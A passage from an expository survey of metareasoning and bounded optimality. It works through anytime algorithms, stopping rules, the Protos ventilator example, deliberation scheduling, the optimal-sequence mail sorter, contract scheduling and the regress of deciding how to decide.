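| 30 | 87.5 | 30 | 57.5 |
| 40 | 93.8 | 40 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 96.9 | 50 | 46.9 |

Each second of computing subtracts one point from the net value, so the planner should stop when another second would improve the route by only one point. The value of the route after $t$ seconds is $100(1 - 2^{-t/10})$, which rises at a rate of about $6.93 \times 2^{-t/10}$ points per second. That rate falls to one after 27.9 seconds, when the route is worth 85.6 and the net value is 57.6. After 100 seconds the route would be almost perfect, but the net value would be slightly below zero, which is worse than not starting. If each second subtracted two points instead of one, the best stopping time would be 17.9 seconds.

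### Protos and the patient on the ward

Doctors in intensive care often face the same choice between a better answer and an earlier one. Horvitz's Protos project at Stanford studied how a program could use decision theory to control its own reasoning in such cases. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) illustrates the method with a hypothetical 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or be in respiratory failure. The program must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator.

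Both mistakes are dangerous. If she is in respiratory failure and doctors don't treat her at once, she is at high risk of cardiac arrest. If they ventilate her needlessly and she has severe lung disease, it may take a long time to wean her off the machine, and she could spend weeks in hospital at high risk of dying from something like pneumonia.

The program begins with the probability of respiratory failure at which the two choices are equally good. Let $B$ be the benefit of ventilating a patient who is in failure, and $L$ the harm of ventilating one who isn't. Ventilation is the better choice when the probability of failure is above

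$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+B}$$

The 1989 paper gives no utilities for this patient, so suppose that $B$ is 80 points and $L$ is 20. The threshold is then 0.2.

Next, the program has to work out the probability that she is in failure. It uses a belief network, a diagram of facts and the probabilistic links between them. This one has 37 nodes, which represent clinical findings and the physical states that could explain them. Computing an exact probability from such a network can take a very long time because the links form loops, so one fact may affect another by several routes.

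Protos used an anytime algorithm from 1988 for this step, which *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 2013) describes in detail. The algorithm breaks the loops by assuming particular values for a few of the nodes. One version did this for five nodes, which have 144 possible combinations of values. Each combination gives a subproblem that is easy to solve, and the exact answer is the average of all 144 results, weighted by the probability of each combination.

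The program solves the most probable combinations first. At any point it can calculate a lower bound on the final answer by assuming that every unsolved subproblem will give a probability of 0, and an upper bound by assuming that each will give 1. The gap between the bounds equals the total weight of the unsolved subproblems. For example, if the solved subproblems have a total weight of 0.7 and contribute 0.3 to the answer, the unsolved ones have a weight of 0.3, so the final probability must lie between 0.3 and 0.6.

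Each subproblem took 12 seconds on a computer with a 17 MHz Motorola processor, so solving all 144 would take almost half an hour. In a typical run, however, the gap between the bounds halved about every three subproblems, to about 0.5 after 36 seconds and 0.25 after 72. If all the combinations had been equally probable, halving the gap would have taken 72 subproblems, or more than 14 minutes.

The program now has to decide whether to recommend a treatment or keep computing. It estimates the value of further computation from how much the bounds are expected to narrow. If the bounds are the only information it has about the final probability, it treats every value between them as equally likely and acts on the midpoint.

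Suppose the bounds are 0 and 0.5. The midpoint is 0.25, which is above the threshold, so the program would recommend the ventilator if it had to act now. At that probability, ventilating is worth $0.25 \times 80 - 0.75 \times 20 = 5$ points more than not ventilating. Another 36 seconds should halve the gap to 0.25 and put the new midpoint between 0.125 and 0.375. If the new midpoint is below 0.2, the program will change its recommendation. If every midpoint in that range is equally likely, the better choice would be worth about 6.1 points on average, an improvement of 1.1.

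This leaves out the harm of waiting. If the patient is in failure, ventilation helps her less the longer it is delayed. Suppose a delay of 36 seconds reduces its benefit from 80 points to 77. Waiting is then worth about 5.5 points on average, still more than the 5 points from acting now. If the delay reduces the benefit to 71, waiting is worth only 4.4, and the program should recommend the ventilator immediately. After each round of computing, the program repeats the calculation with the new bounds, until the expected value of continuing is no longer positive.

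Horvitz and colleagues found that, with sample utilities, the program could often settle the treatment decision well before it had computed the final probability. They also reported that a bounding algorithm could deliver much of the value of a complete, instantaneous computation long before it finished. These preliminary results concern computation on the intensive-care network, not the treatment of real patients.

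### Setting a time or checking along the way

Protos reconsidered whether to continue after each round instead of fixing a run time in advance. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the algorithm's progress varies between problems. When the performance profile is reliable and the loss from delay is known, Hansen and Zilberstein consider it enough to set the run time before starting.

Suppose instead that half of a route planner's problems are easy and half are hard, and it can't tell which kind it has until it has run for ten seconds. Each second again takes one point off its score.

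| Run time (seconds) | Value of the route, easy problem | Value of the route, hard problem | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 45 |
| 20 | 95 | 50 | 52.5 |
| 30 | 97 | 70 | 53.5 |
| 40 | 98 | 75 | 46.5 |

If the planner must set its run time in advance, it should choose 30 seconds, for an average net value of 53.5. If it checks its progress after 10 seconds, it can stop there on an easy problem, for a net value of 80, and continue to 30 seconds on a hard one, for a net value of 40. The average is then 60.

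To revise its plans in this way, an agent needs a more detailed profile. Hansen and Zilberstein use $\Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)$, the probability that an answer of quality $q_i$ will improve to $q_j$ if the algorithm runs for another $\Delta t$. This assumes that the agent can predict further progress from the current quality alone.

The simplest way to use this profile is to apply the myopic rule to one interval of computing at a time. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the rule is optimal if evaluating it takes negligible time, improvements shrink as the answer gets better, and each extra second of delay lowers the answer's value by at least as much as the last. Many algorithms have diminishing returns, so the rule often works well.

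The myopic rule fails when progress pauses and then resumes, which can happen in Protos. Suppose the bounds on the patient's probability of failure are 0.1 and 0.6, so the midpoint is 0.35. After another 36 seconds, the new midpoint will be between 0.225 and 0.475. That whole range is above the threshold of 0.2, so the next 36 seconds can't change the recommendation, and the rule stops. But there is one chance in five that the final probability is below 0.2. Learning the final probability would be worth a point on average if it took no time. Hansen and Zilberstein note that Horvitz saw this weakness in the bounding algorithm and suggested looking several steps ahead.

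Their own method looks all the way ahead. It works backwards from the last moment at which the algorithm could still be running, and finds the value of being in each possible situation:

$$V(q_i,t) = \max\Big\{U(q_i,t),\ \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V(q_j,t+\Delta t)\Big\}$$

The agent can stop and use its current answer, or continue for one interval and then make the best choice again. The designer can work out in advance which option is better at each time and quality level and store the results in a table, so the agent only has to look up the entry for the current time and quality. The work of building the table grows with the number of time steps and the square of the number of quality levels. Hansen and Zilberstein also extend the method to cases where checking progress takes time, so that the agent decides how often to check as well as when to stop.

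Monitoring works only if the agent can assess how good its current answer is, which can be hard. A route planner can calculate the length of its current route, but 250 miles might be the shortest possible length for one set of addresses and two and a half times the shortest possible length for another. The planner would have to solve the problem completely to find out how far its route is from the best one. It can instead use a bound, as Protos did, or some other estimate of quality. If the estimate is poor, the agent may stop too early or too late even if it checks constantly.

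### Dividing time among several problems

Dean and Boddy's robot may have several objects on the belt at once but only one processor to analyse them, so it then has to choose which object to think about as well as how long to think. Dean and Boddy called this deliberation scheduling.

The method works backwards from the last deadline. It divides the available time into small slices and gives each slice to the procedure that would gain the most from it, considering only objects that will not have reached the end of the belt by then. Once it has allocated all the time, the robot can analyse the objects in the order they will reach the end.

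Suppose object A reaches the end in 6 seconds and object B in 12. Each second spent on A is worth 8 points for the first four seconds and 2 after that. Each second on B is worth 10 points for the first five seconds and 4 after that. The last six seconds can only go to B, since A will be gone. Those six seconds include all five of B's 10-point seconds, so any additional time on B adds only 4 points per second. The method therefore gives four of the first six seconds to A and the other two to B, for a total of 94 points.

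A robot that worked on whatever gained the most at each moment would start with B and stay on it for five seconds. It would then have one second for A before A reached the end, and would finish with 82 points. The backward method does better because it takes into account that the robot can work on B later.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, describe a later use of the method for a robot courier. The robot has one anytime algorithm for ordering its deliveries and another for finding paths between addresses. It must choose the order before it sets off, but can keep improving the paths until the latest time it can leave. Boddy and Dean also developed a version for events whose timing is uncertain, which weighs the benefit of thinking about an event against the chance that it has already happened.

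Giving each slice of time to the procedure with the steepest curve depends on diminishing returns. If a procedure achieves nothing for five seconds and then produces an excellent answer, its curve starts flat, so it may never get any time. Dean and Boddy note that scheduling such procedures is harder, but that a different method can solve the problem.

The method also assumes that the value of a good response to one event doesn't depend on the response to another. This could easily be false for a robot that assembles parts, because identifying a bolt may be useless if the robot has misidentified the matching nut. Dean and Boddy considered this the hardest of their assumptions to relax, and kept it. They also ignored the time that scheduling itself takes, which is reasonable for a few predicted events but less so for hundreds.

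Even for a single event, more time for thought doesn't always help. The longer the robot spends planning its grasp from a camera image, the further the object will have moved by the time it acts. The robot might do better to wait for a newer image, although it would then have less time to analyse it. Dean and Boddy suggested measuring how quality depends on both the time spent thinking and the age of the data, and using the results to choose when to take the image.

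### When the profile is wrong

Each of these methods can lead to a bad choice if its profile doesn't match the problem. Suppose the designer measured the route planner from the first example on small towns, where each ten seconds of planning halved the gap between its route and a perfect one, but the planner is now used in a city where halving the gap takes 20 seconds. It would still stop after 27.9 seconds, for a net value of 34.1, when stopping at 35.9 seconds would give the best net value, 35.3. The loss is small here, but it can be much larger when the measured and actual curves differ in shape as well as speed.

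A change of machine causes the same difficulty. If the planner moves to a computer twice as fast, it should stop after 19.0 seconds, with a net value of 73.8. With the old profile, it would continue for 27.9 seconds and end up with 70.0. Both values are well above the 57.6 it could achieve on the slower computer, but the planner doesn't use that comparison because it only decides when to stop.

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, point out other drawbacks of measuring profiles offline. Designers often have to solve more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks for complex problems and may be infeasible for very hard ones. They must also guess what kinds of problems the agent will meet, and measure again whenever they change the algorithm. Even a profile measured on the right mix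 of problems is an average, which may not fit any particular problem well.

An alternative method needs no sample problems. While the algorithm runs, the agent records the quality of its answers and fits a curve to these measurements to predict future progress. About every tenth of a second, it updates the curve and decides whether to continue. It can either consider only the next interval, as the myopic rule does, or look for the best stopping point on the rest of the curve.

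Svegliato and colleagues compared this method with Hansen and Zilberstein's on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. On problems with 50 to 90 cities, they measured how much utility each method lost compared with stopping at the best possible time. When both methods looked all the way ahead, the new one lost 1.1% to 1.6% on average, and the older one 1.8% to 3.7%. Looking only one interval ahead was far worse, with losses of 14% to 37% for the new method and 34% to 57% for the older one. On this task, whether the agent looked past the next interval mattered much more than whether it used an offline profile.

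The profile mattered more in simulations of a robot planning a safe path. On one map of a coal mine, the new method scored 88 and the older one 56 when both looked all the way ahead. Svegliato and colleagues attribute the gap to large differences between problems, which a single profile couldn't capture. The result is consistent with Hansen and Zilberstein's proof, because their policy is optimal only if the profile models the algorithm accurately.

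When an agent fits a curve during the run, its early predictions can be inaccurate because it has little data. In the travelling salesman tests, the prediction error was as high as 21% at first and fell below 7% by the end. The agent also has to assume a general shape for the curve. Svegliato and colleagues chose shapes that level off, as the progress of most anytime algorithms does, so the predictions could be wrong for an algorithm that progresses differently.

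*Stop! Planner Time*, by Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, combines the two approaches. Its agent learns profiles from past runs, but its predictions also account for the difficulty of the current problem and the internal state of the planning algorithm. The agent can therefore expect slower progress on a hard problem from the start.

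## What is the best program for a limited machine?

Every method described so far uses some computation to decide what to compute. MGSS\* took time to choose its search steps, and an agent that refits a curve ten times a second has slightly less time for the problem itself. An agent that looked for the ideal sequence of computations before every decision could easily miss its deadline. Russell and Subramanian proposed that the designer do this optimisation instead, by looking for the best program that a given machine can run. That program would include metareasoning only where it improves decisions enough to justify the time it takes.

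This changes which agents count as rational. Good's simple rule for controlling a chess search falls short of the type II standard, but the best program a machine can run might still use a rule of that kind. Russell and Subramanian argue that nobody can justify such a rule by looking at a single decision, because the justification depends on the whole range of positions the program will encounter.

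Philosophers had similarly moved from act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, to rule utilitarianism, which judges general policies, though their reasons had little to do with computing. In game theory, the change can reverse a result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, although both would gain if both cooperated. Players with unlimited reasoning who know how many rounds they will play defect in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a bounded optimality result that limits memory instead of speed.

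### Agents, machines and programs

Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987, and Russell and Wefald later tied it to the machine that runs the agent. Russell and Subramanian defined it precisely, starting from the agent's behaviour. An agent function $f$ specifies what the agent does at each moment, given everything it has perceived up to then. The action can be to do nothing, for example while the agent is still computing.

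An architecture $M$ is the machine that runs the agent's program, with its fixed speed and memory. At each time step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, and produces a new internal state and an action. It can execute only a finite number of instructions per step. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that $M$ can run, and $Agent(l,M)$ the agent function that results from running program $l$ on $M$. The feasible agent functions are those that some program produces on this machine:

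$$Feasible(M) = \{f : f = Agent(l,M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M\}$$

A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right outputs, but it is feasible only if some program returns them at the right times. A calculatively rational chess program, for instance, computes the best move but takes so long that it loses on time.

The designer also needs a way to score programs. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to the whole history of events that an agent brings about. It belongs to the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not represent it. If the designer considers several environments possible, $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the program's average score over the set $\mathbf{E}$, weighted by the probability of each environment. The bounded-optimal program is

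$$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

The designer takes the machine as given and looks for the best program to run on it. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules. Some program therefore always meets the standard of being the best the machine can run, whereas there may be no program that makes the machine perfectly rational. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't say which program is best.

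Later writers have kept an agent's limits in its definition. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) describes an agent in terms of its own internal states, since an agent can't access the full state of its environment. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) contrasts limited agents with AIXI, an idealised agent that evaluates its options over every computable environment. AIXI's definition leaves out the computation saved by doing a long calculation once and reusing the result, which can determine which program is best on a real machine.

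### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian worked out the optimal program for a simple class of agents. Decisions arrive in separate episodes, and each episode ends when the agent acts. The agent has several ready-made decision procedures, each with a known run time and a quality, meaning the expected reward from following its recommendation. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. The machine runs them in turn until a deadline arrives or the sequence ends, then follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

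Their example has three procedures, called quick, medium and slow here. The quick one has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the medium one has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the slow one has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If the agent faces a known deadline, the optimal program runs only the best procedure that can finish in time. With 6 seconds available, that is the medium procedure, worth 0.5. If the agent ran the quick procedure first, the medium one would not finish until 7 seconds, and the agent would have only the quick procedure's result, worth 0.2.

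If there is no deadline but each second of computation reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$, the optimal program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest net value, $q_i - ct_i$. When $c = 0.05$, the net value is 0.1 for the quick procedure, 0.25 for the medium one and 0.35 for the slow one. When $c$ is above 0.1, none of the three is worth running.

A sequence can be useful when the deadline is uncertain. Russell and Subramanian assume that the agent gets a signal when the deadline arrives and can act at once on the best answer it has. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds.

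| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 2, 7 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 2, 9 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers, but it is not the best choice because it misses the deadline seven times in ten. Adding it after the quick and medium procedures makes no difference, because it would finish at 14 seconds, which is too late.

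Russell and Subramanian give quick-then-medium as a bounded-optimal program, but by their own formula the medium procedure alone does equally well. Running the quick procedure first delays the medium one by 2 seconds, which lowers its chance of finishing from 0.5 to 0.3 and reduces the expected value by 0.1. But the agent then has an answer worth 0.2 if the deadline falls while the medium procedure is running. This happens half the time, so it adds 0.1 to the expected value. The loss and gain are equal only because each procedure's quality is 0.1 per second of run time. If the quick procedure had quality 0.3 instead, the sequence would be worth 0.30 and the medium procedure alone still 0.25. Most real procedures have diminishing returns, which favour running a quick one first.

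To find the best sequence from a large set, the designer can ignore any sequence in which a worse procedure follows a better one. The agent would never use the worse answer, and removing that procedure lets everything after it finish earlier. The remaining sequences run in order of increasing quality, and their value has a simple form:

$$V(s) = \sum_i (q_i - q_{i-1})\,\Pr(\text{deadline after } T_i)$$

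where $T_i$ is the time at which procedure $i$ finishes and $q_0 = 0$. Each procedure adds its improvement over the previous one, multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time. For quick-then-medium, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25, as before.

With 40 procedures there are still about a trillion ordered sequences. However, the designer can build a table of the best value achievable by any sequence that ends with a given procedure at a given time, filling in the entries for longer sequences from those for shorter ones. The number of steps grows with $n^2L$, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ is their total run time. For 40 procedures that take 1 to 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million steps.

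### Sorting the mail

A mail-sorting machine has to read each letter's postcode and send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives, at an uncertain time, or it jams. Russell and Subramanian simulated such a machine, based on a real system that used one neural network on a chip. They assumed that a network with a run time of $t$ seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59% for one second, 83% for two and 99% for five.

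The designer could choose from 40 networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. The sorter could also send a letter to a reject bin, which took no time. The arrival of the next letter served as the signal to act, so this sorter never jammed. Russell and Subramanian compared the optimal sequence of networks with three simpler programs, each of which used one network and rejected the letter if it didn't finish:

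- **Best single network.** The designer picks the network with the highest expected utility.
- **50% rule.** The designer picks the network whose run time equals the average interval between letters, intended to finish half the time.
- **90% rule.** The designer picks a network that will finish nine times in ten.

Utility per second combined accuracy, the share of letters rejected and the speed of sorting. It peaked at about six letters a minute for both the optimal sequence and the best single network, and at that rate it was about 7% higher for the sequence. Both ran on the same machine, so the gain required no extra computing.

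The 90% rule did badly when letters arrived an average of 3 seconds apart or less, but it matched the best single network when the average was above 4 seconds. Run time mattered little at those longer intervals, because networks that took more than about 6 seconds were all nearly perfect. The 50% rule matched the best single network only when letters came very fast. It was far worse at intervals above 5 seconds, because it led to longer-running networks that were hardly more accurate and still missed half the letters.

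When letters arrived slowly, the sequence did better than a single long network because it rejected fewer of them. If the next letter came early, the sequence could use the answer from a short network that had already finished, while the single long network had no answer yet. Another test kept the average interval between letters at 20 seconds but varied the spread. The sequence's performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew as the intervals became less regular.

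The size of the 7% gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve and on the weights in the utility measure, so the gain in a real sorting office might be larger or smaller. But if the designer's figures are right, the optimal sequence can't have a lower expected utility than the best single network, because a single network is itself a sequence of length one.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Theorems about strict bounded optimality are hard to prove because a small change in a machine's speed or memory can make a different program optimal. The theory of algorithms avoids a similar difficulty by ignoring constant factors. A sorting method whose run time grows as $n \log n$ is considered better than one whose run time grows as $n^2$, whatever computer each runs on.

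Russell and Subramanian relaxed their standard in the same way. Let $n$ measure the complexity of an environment, and let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. Write $kM$ for the same machine made $k$ times faster. The program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

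$$V^*(l,kM,n) \ge V^*(l',M,n)$$

The rival program still runs on the original machine. A route planner that always takes three times as long as necessary can meet this standard with $k = 3$. A planner that checks every possible route can't, because each added address puts it further behind faster methods, so no fixed speed-up is enough. A version of the definition that allows $k$ times the memory covers limits on space. If a program's value depends only on returning a correct answer quickly, the definition reduces to the usual one for an optimal algorithm.

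The definition uses a machine $k$ times as fast instead of giving the program $k$ times as long, because these programs control their own run time. A program that decides to stop after 20 seconds gains nothing from being allowed to run for 80.

With this looser standard, a designer can build one program that works for every deadline. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein had published the method in 1991. It uses contract algorithms, which must be given their run time in advance and can't be interrupted. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) notes that these are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible algorithms. To make one interruptible, the agent runs it for 1 second, then restarts it with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and keeps the latest finished answer.

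The runs finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes. Just before 31 seconds, for example, the longest finished run took 8 seconds, a little over a quarter of the time used. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) gives the standard measure of this loss, the acceleration ratio:

$$acc(X) = \sup_T \frac{T}{\ell(X,T)}$$

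where $\ell(X,T)$ is the longest run that schedule $X$ has completed by time $T$. For the doubling schedule, the ratio is four. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) interprets it as processor speed. An agent with a processor four times as fast can do as well without knowing the deadline as it could have done on the original processor with the deadline known.

No schedule on a single processor has a ratio below four. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* credits the proof to Zilberstein et al. (*Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*), who also worked out the best schedules for an agent with some statistical information about its deadline. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules reach a ratio of four.

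Russell and Subramanian's universal program runs in sequence the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In the three-procedure example, the best program is no procedure for the 1-second deadline, the quick procedure for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow one for 8. On the original machine, the quick procedure first finishes at 2 seconds and the slow one at 11, so with a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds the universal program is worth 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the optimal program. On a machine four times as fast, the quick procedure first finishes at 0.5 seconds and the slow one at 2.75. The optimal program on the original machine gives its first answer at 2 seconds and its second, worth 0.5, at 7, so the universal program on the faster machine does at least as well at every deadline.

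If the component programs are themselves only asymptotically optimal, and the worst of them needs a speed-up of $k$, the universal program needs a speed-up of $4k$. In the mail-sorting simulation, which used a different accuracy curve, the universal program on the faster machine had higher throughput and accuracy at each arrival rate than the optimal program for that rate on the original machine.

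The universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. If it gets a signal at the deadline, it can stop then. If instead an answer loses value with delay, the designer has to give the program a target quality that depends on how fast the value falls, and the program stops once it has an answer that good. Russell and Subramanian call this target an aspiration level, Simon's term for the price at which a house seller accepts an offer. They set this level by calculating what the optimal program would achieve.

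### The designer's problem is hard too

In *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, Das (2006) supports bounded optimality, which leaves the optimisation to the designer, as the goal of agent design. Das acknowledges that for any reasonably complex problem, finding the optimal program will be extremely hard, and proving that it is optimal may be too. But Das argues that the designer has to solve the problem only once, while an agent with metalevel rationality would have to solve a similar one before each decision. A year of design work may be worthwhile for a program that will make millions of decisions.

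Some design problems are too hard to solve even with a year of work. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) examines how hard it is to determine whether an agent with very little memory can carry out a given task. The simplest agent in the paper, called "reactive", chooses its action from the current state of the environment alone, so its program is a list with one action for each state. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are about a trillion possible lists.

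If the environment responds predictably, the designer can check a list by running it. Finding a list that works is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. If the environment can respond in several ways, the problem is probably even harder, because the designer must check each list against every possible response.

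For the agents that Laurence and colleagues studied, a memory limit makes this design problem no harder. The problem is equally hard for agents that remember everything in predictable environments and, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, harder for them in unpredictable ones. Critics of constrained optimisation, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, have argued instead that every added constraint makes the mathematics more demanding.

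Cognitive scientists have debated the same issue for human minds. The theory of resource rationality holds that people make good use of limited computing power, often by using simple rules of thumb. Its proponents Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths suggest that people rarely need to work out which rule is best, because evolution has already found good mechanisms for most decisions. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, reply that this shifts the hard problem to evolution without explaining how evolution could solve it.

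Rich and colleagues describe the task as finding a mental architecture whose actions are good enough on average over a set of situations and whose use of resources stays below a limit. They then show how to translate a known hard puzzle into this task. The puzzle is to choose from a collection of three-member groups so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group. A fast general method for finding resource-rational architectures would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. Evolution is a randomised search, but they argue that randomness doesn't exempt it from the limits on other fast methods.

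Settling for a good-enough architecture doesn't avoid the problem in general, since the quality required in their model can be below the maximum. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* reaches a similar result for collections of simple rules, and finds that having the rules evolve together with the environment doesn't help. By contrast, it is easy to design an agent that considers every action in every possible situation and picks the best. Its program is short but would take an astronomical time to run.

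These results rule out a fast method that works for every possible set of situations, but they don't make every design problem hard. Russell and Subramanian could find the optimal program for the mail sorter quickly because they allowed only fixed sequences of ready-made networks. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a wider choice of programs, which is one reason they introduced the asymptotic version. Rich and colleagues speculate that minds cope because most of the problems they face in the world can be solved.

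Das recommends using the best program found so far, without waiting for a proof that it is optimal. The definition is still useful because it lets us compare two programs by their expected results on the same machine and the same problems.

### Which problems does the designer expect?

That comparison depends on the set of environments and their probabilities, which the designer has to supply. If the designer expects the deadline to be equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the medium procedure alone and the sequence quick-then-medium are tied for best. But either can be a poor choice if the deadlines turn out differently. If they fall between 0 and 4 seconds, the medium procedure never finishes, so it is worth nothing, while the sequence is worth 0.1. If they always fall at 6 seconds, the medium procedure is worth 0.5 and the sequence only 0.2.

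The universal program removes this dependence only for the timing of decisions, and it needs a faster machine to do so. The designer must still know which decisions the agent will face and how good each procedure's answers are.

Russell and Subramanian consider a designer who replaces some of the guesswork with data, learning the procedures from past episodes and then arranging them in the best order. If each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible one with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the program's value is at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ below the optimum. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\epsilon_q = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.04. The bound holds with high probability if there are enough past episodes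 and future ones come from the same distribution.

An agent that has to learn while it works can't count on a long record of similar episodes. In Das's example, an agent called Mary must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns the right answer after each. Even if the designer knows exactly how much computing Mary can use, no single learning method is clearly best across all the subjects she might be asked about. Das proposes testing agents on problems as close as possible to those they would meet in the real world. This makes the comparison more relevant, but someone still has to decide which part of the real world the problems should come from.

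What counts as a good program for one problem also depends on which other problems the agent is expected to face. An agent that books flights, holds conversations and manages investments has to divide its memory and time among these tasks. Das points out that the best program overall may be worse at each task than a program that could use the whole machine for it. Some human rules of thumb that look like errors in the laboratory might be efficient because they leave capacity for other tasks.

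Russell and Subramanian's learning method runs outside the agent, before the agent starts work. They acknowledge that an agent that learns for itself may have no stable best program. If its memory is too small to hold one program that suits every situation it will meet, it has to plan over a shorter period and rewrite itself as its program becomes obsolete.

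## How can an agent afford to reason about its own reasoning?

A chess program deciding whether to search for another twenty seconds has to estimate what the search is worth, which takes time. The program could first check whether the estimate is worth making, but that check also takes time, and so does deciding whether to check.

In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) writes this regress as a series of problems. Let $P$ be the original problem, such as finding the best move, and let $F$ stand for adding the cost of solving a problem to the problem itself. Then $F(P)$ is the problem of deciding how much effort to spend on finding the move, $F^2(P)$ is the problem of deciding how much to spend on solving $F(P)$, and so on without end. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage thought it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that a person chooses, but suspected that this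 would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

The regress is awkward for any theory that requires a limited agent to think for the best amount of time. In 1964 the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt described an "optimally imperfect decision", in which the decision maker refines a calculation until the cost of refining it further equals the expected gain. Such a theory assumes that the agent can't solve $P$, and Conlisk asks why the agent should then be able to solve $F(P)$, which is often more complicated. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same objection within artificial intelligence, arguing that a theory that counts the cost of evaluating options should also count the cost of the search that weighs those costs.

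People do stop deliberating, and according to *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), the philosophical problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop at any particular point. Conlisk advises economists to model $P$ and $F(P)$ and ignore the rest, and defends this mostly as a compromise. A better defence is available if the decision maker faces a long series of similar problems, because it might then gradually adjust its effort to the right amount without calculating it. But the right amount would have to stay the same from one problem to the next, and the adjustment would have to reach it.

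### A theory without a contradiction

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress doesn't make the theory inconsistent. Suppose an agent can take \$100, or take a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and \$200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know whether it's prime. It could try to compute the answer, but it may be unsure whether its calculator can handle the job. It might then consider buying a book of algorithms, and it may be unsure about that too.

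Lipman imagines a theorist who adds these options to a model of the agent level by level, along with the agent's uncertainty about each one, until the model includes every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty. An ordinary infinite series of levels generally isn't enough. For example, a procedure that runs one computation about the first level, then one about the second, and so on, appears only after all the finite levels, and it brings new uncertainty with it. Lipman proves that the additions eventually stop if the theorist continues far enough, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. The proof assumes a limit, which can be very large, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from one computation. In the finished model, the agent picks whichever option looks best to it, and there is no further level at which it could have chosen badly.

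This removes the contradiction but is little help to an engineer. Lipman proves that a complete model exists without showing how to construct one, and he takes the agent's perceptions as given, however inaccurate. The agent itself never works through the levels. Lipman also points out that even in the complete model, no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself.

### The first metalevel is already hard

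In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) use three simple cases to show that $F(P)$ is often hard.

In the first case, a newspaper company has from midnight to 5 a.m. to improve the routes of its delivery trucks in three cities. It knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. In five hours it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by using three hours on the first city and two on the second. If it had six hours, it should use them all on the third city, which would save 4 units. Finding the best way to divide the hours is NP-complete, because a fast general method would also solve the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

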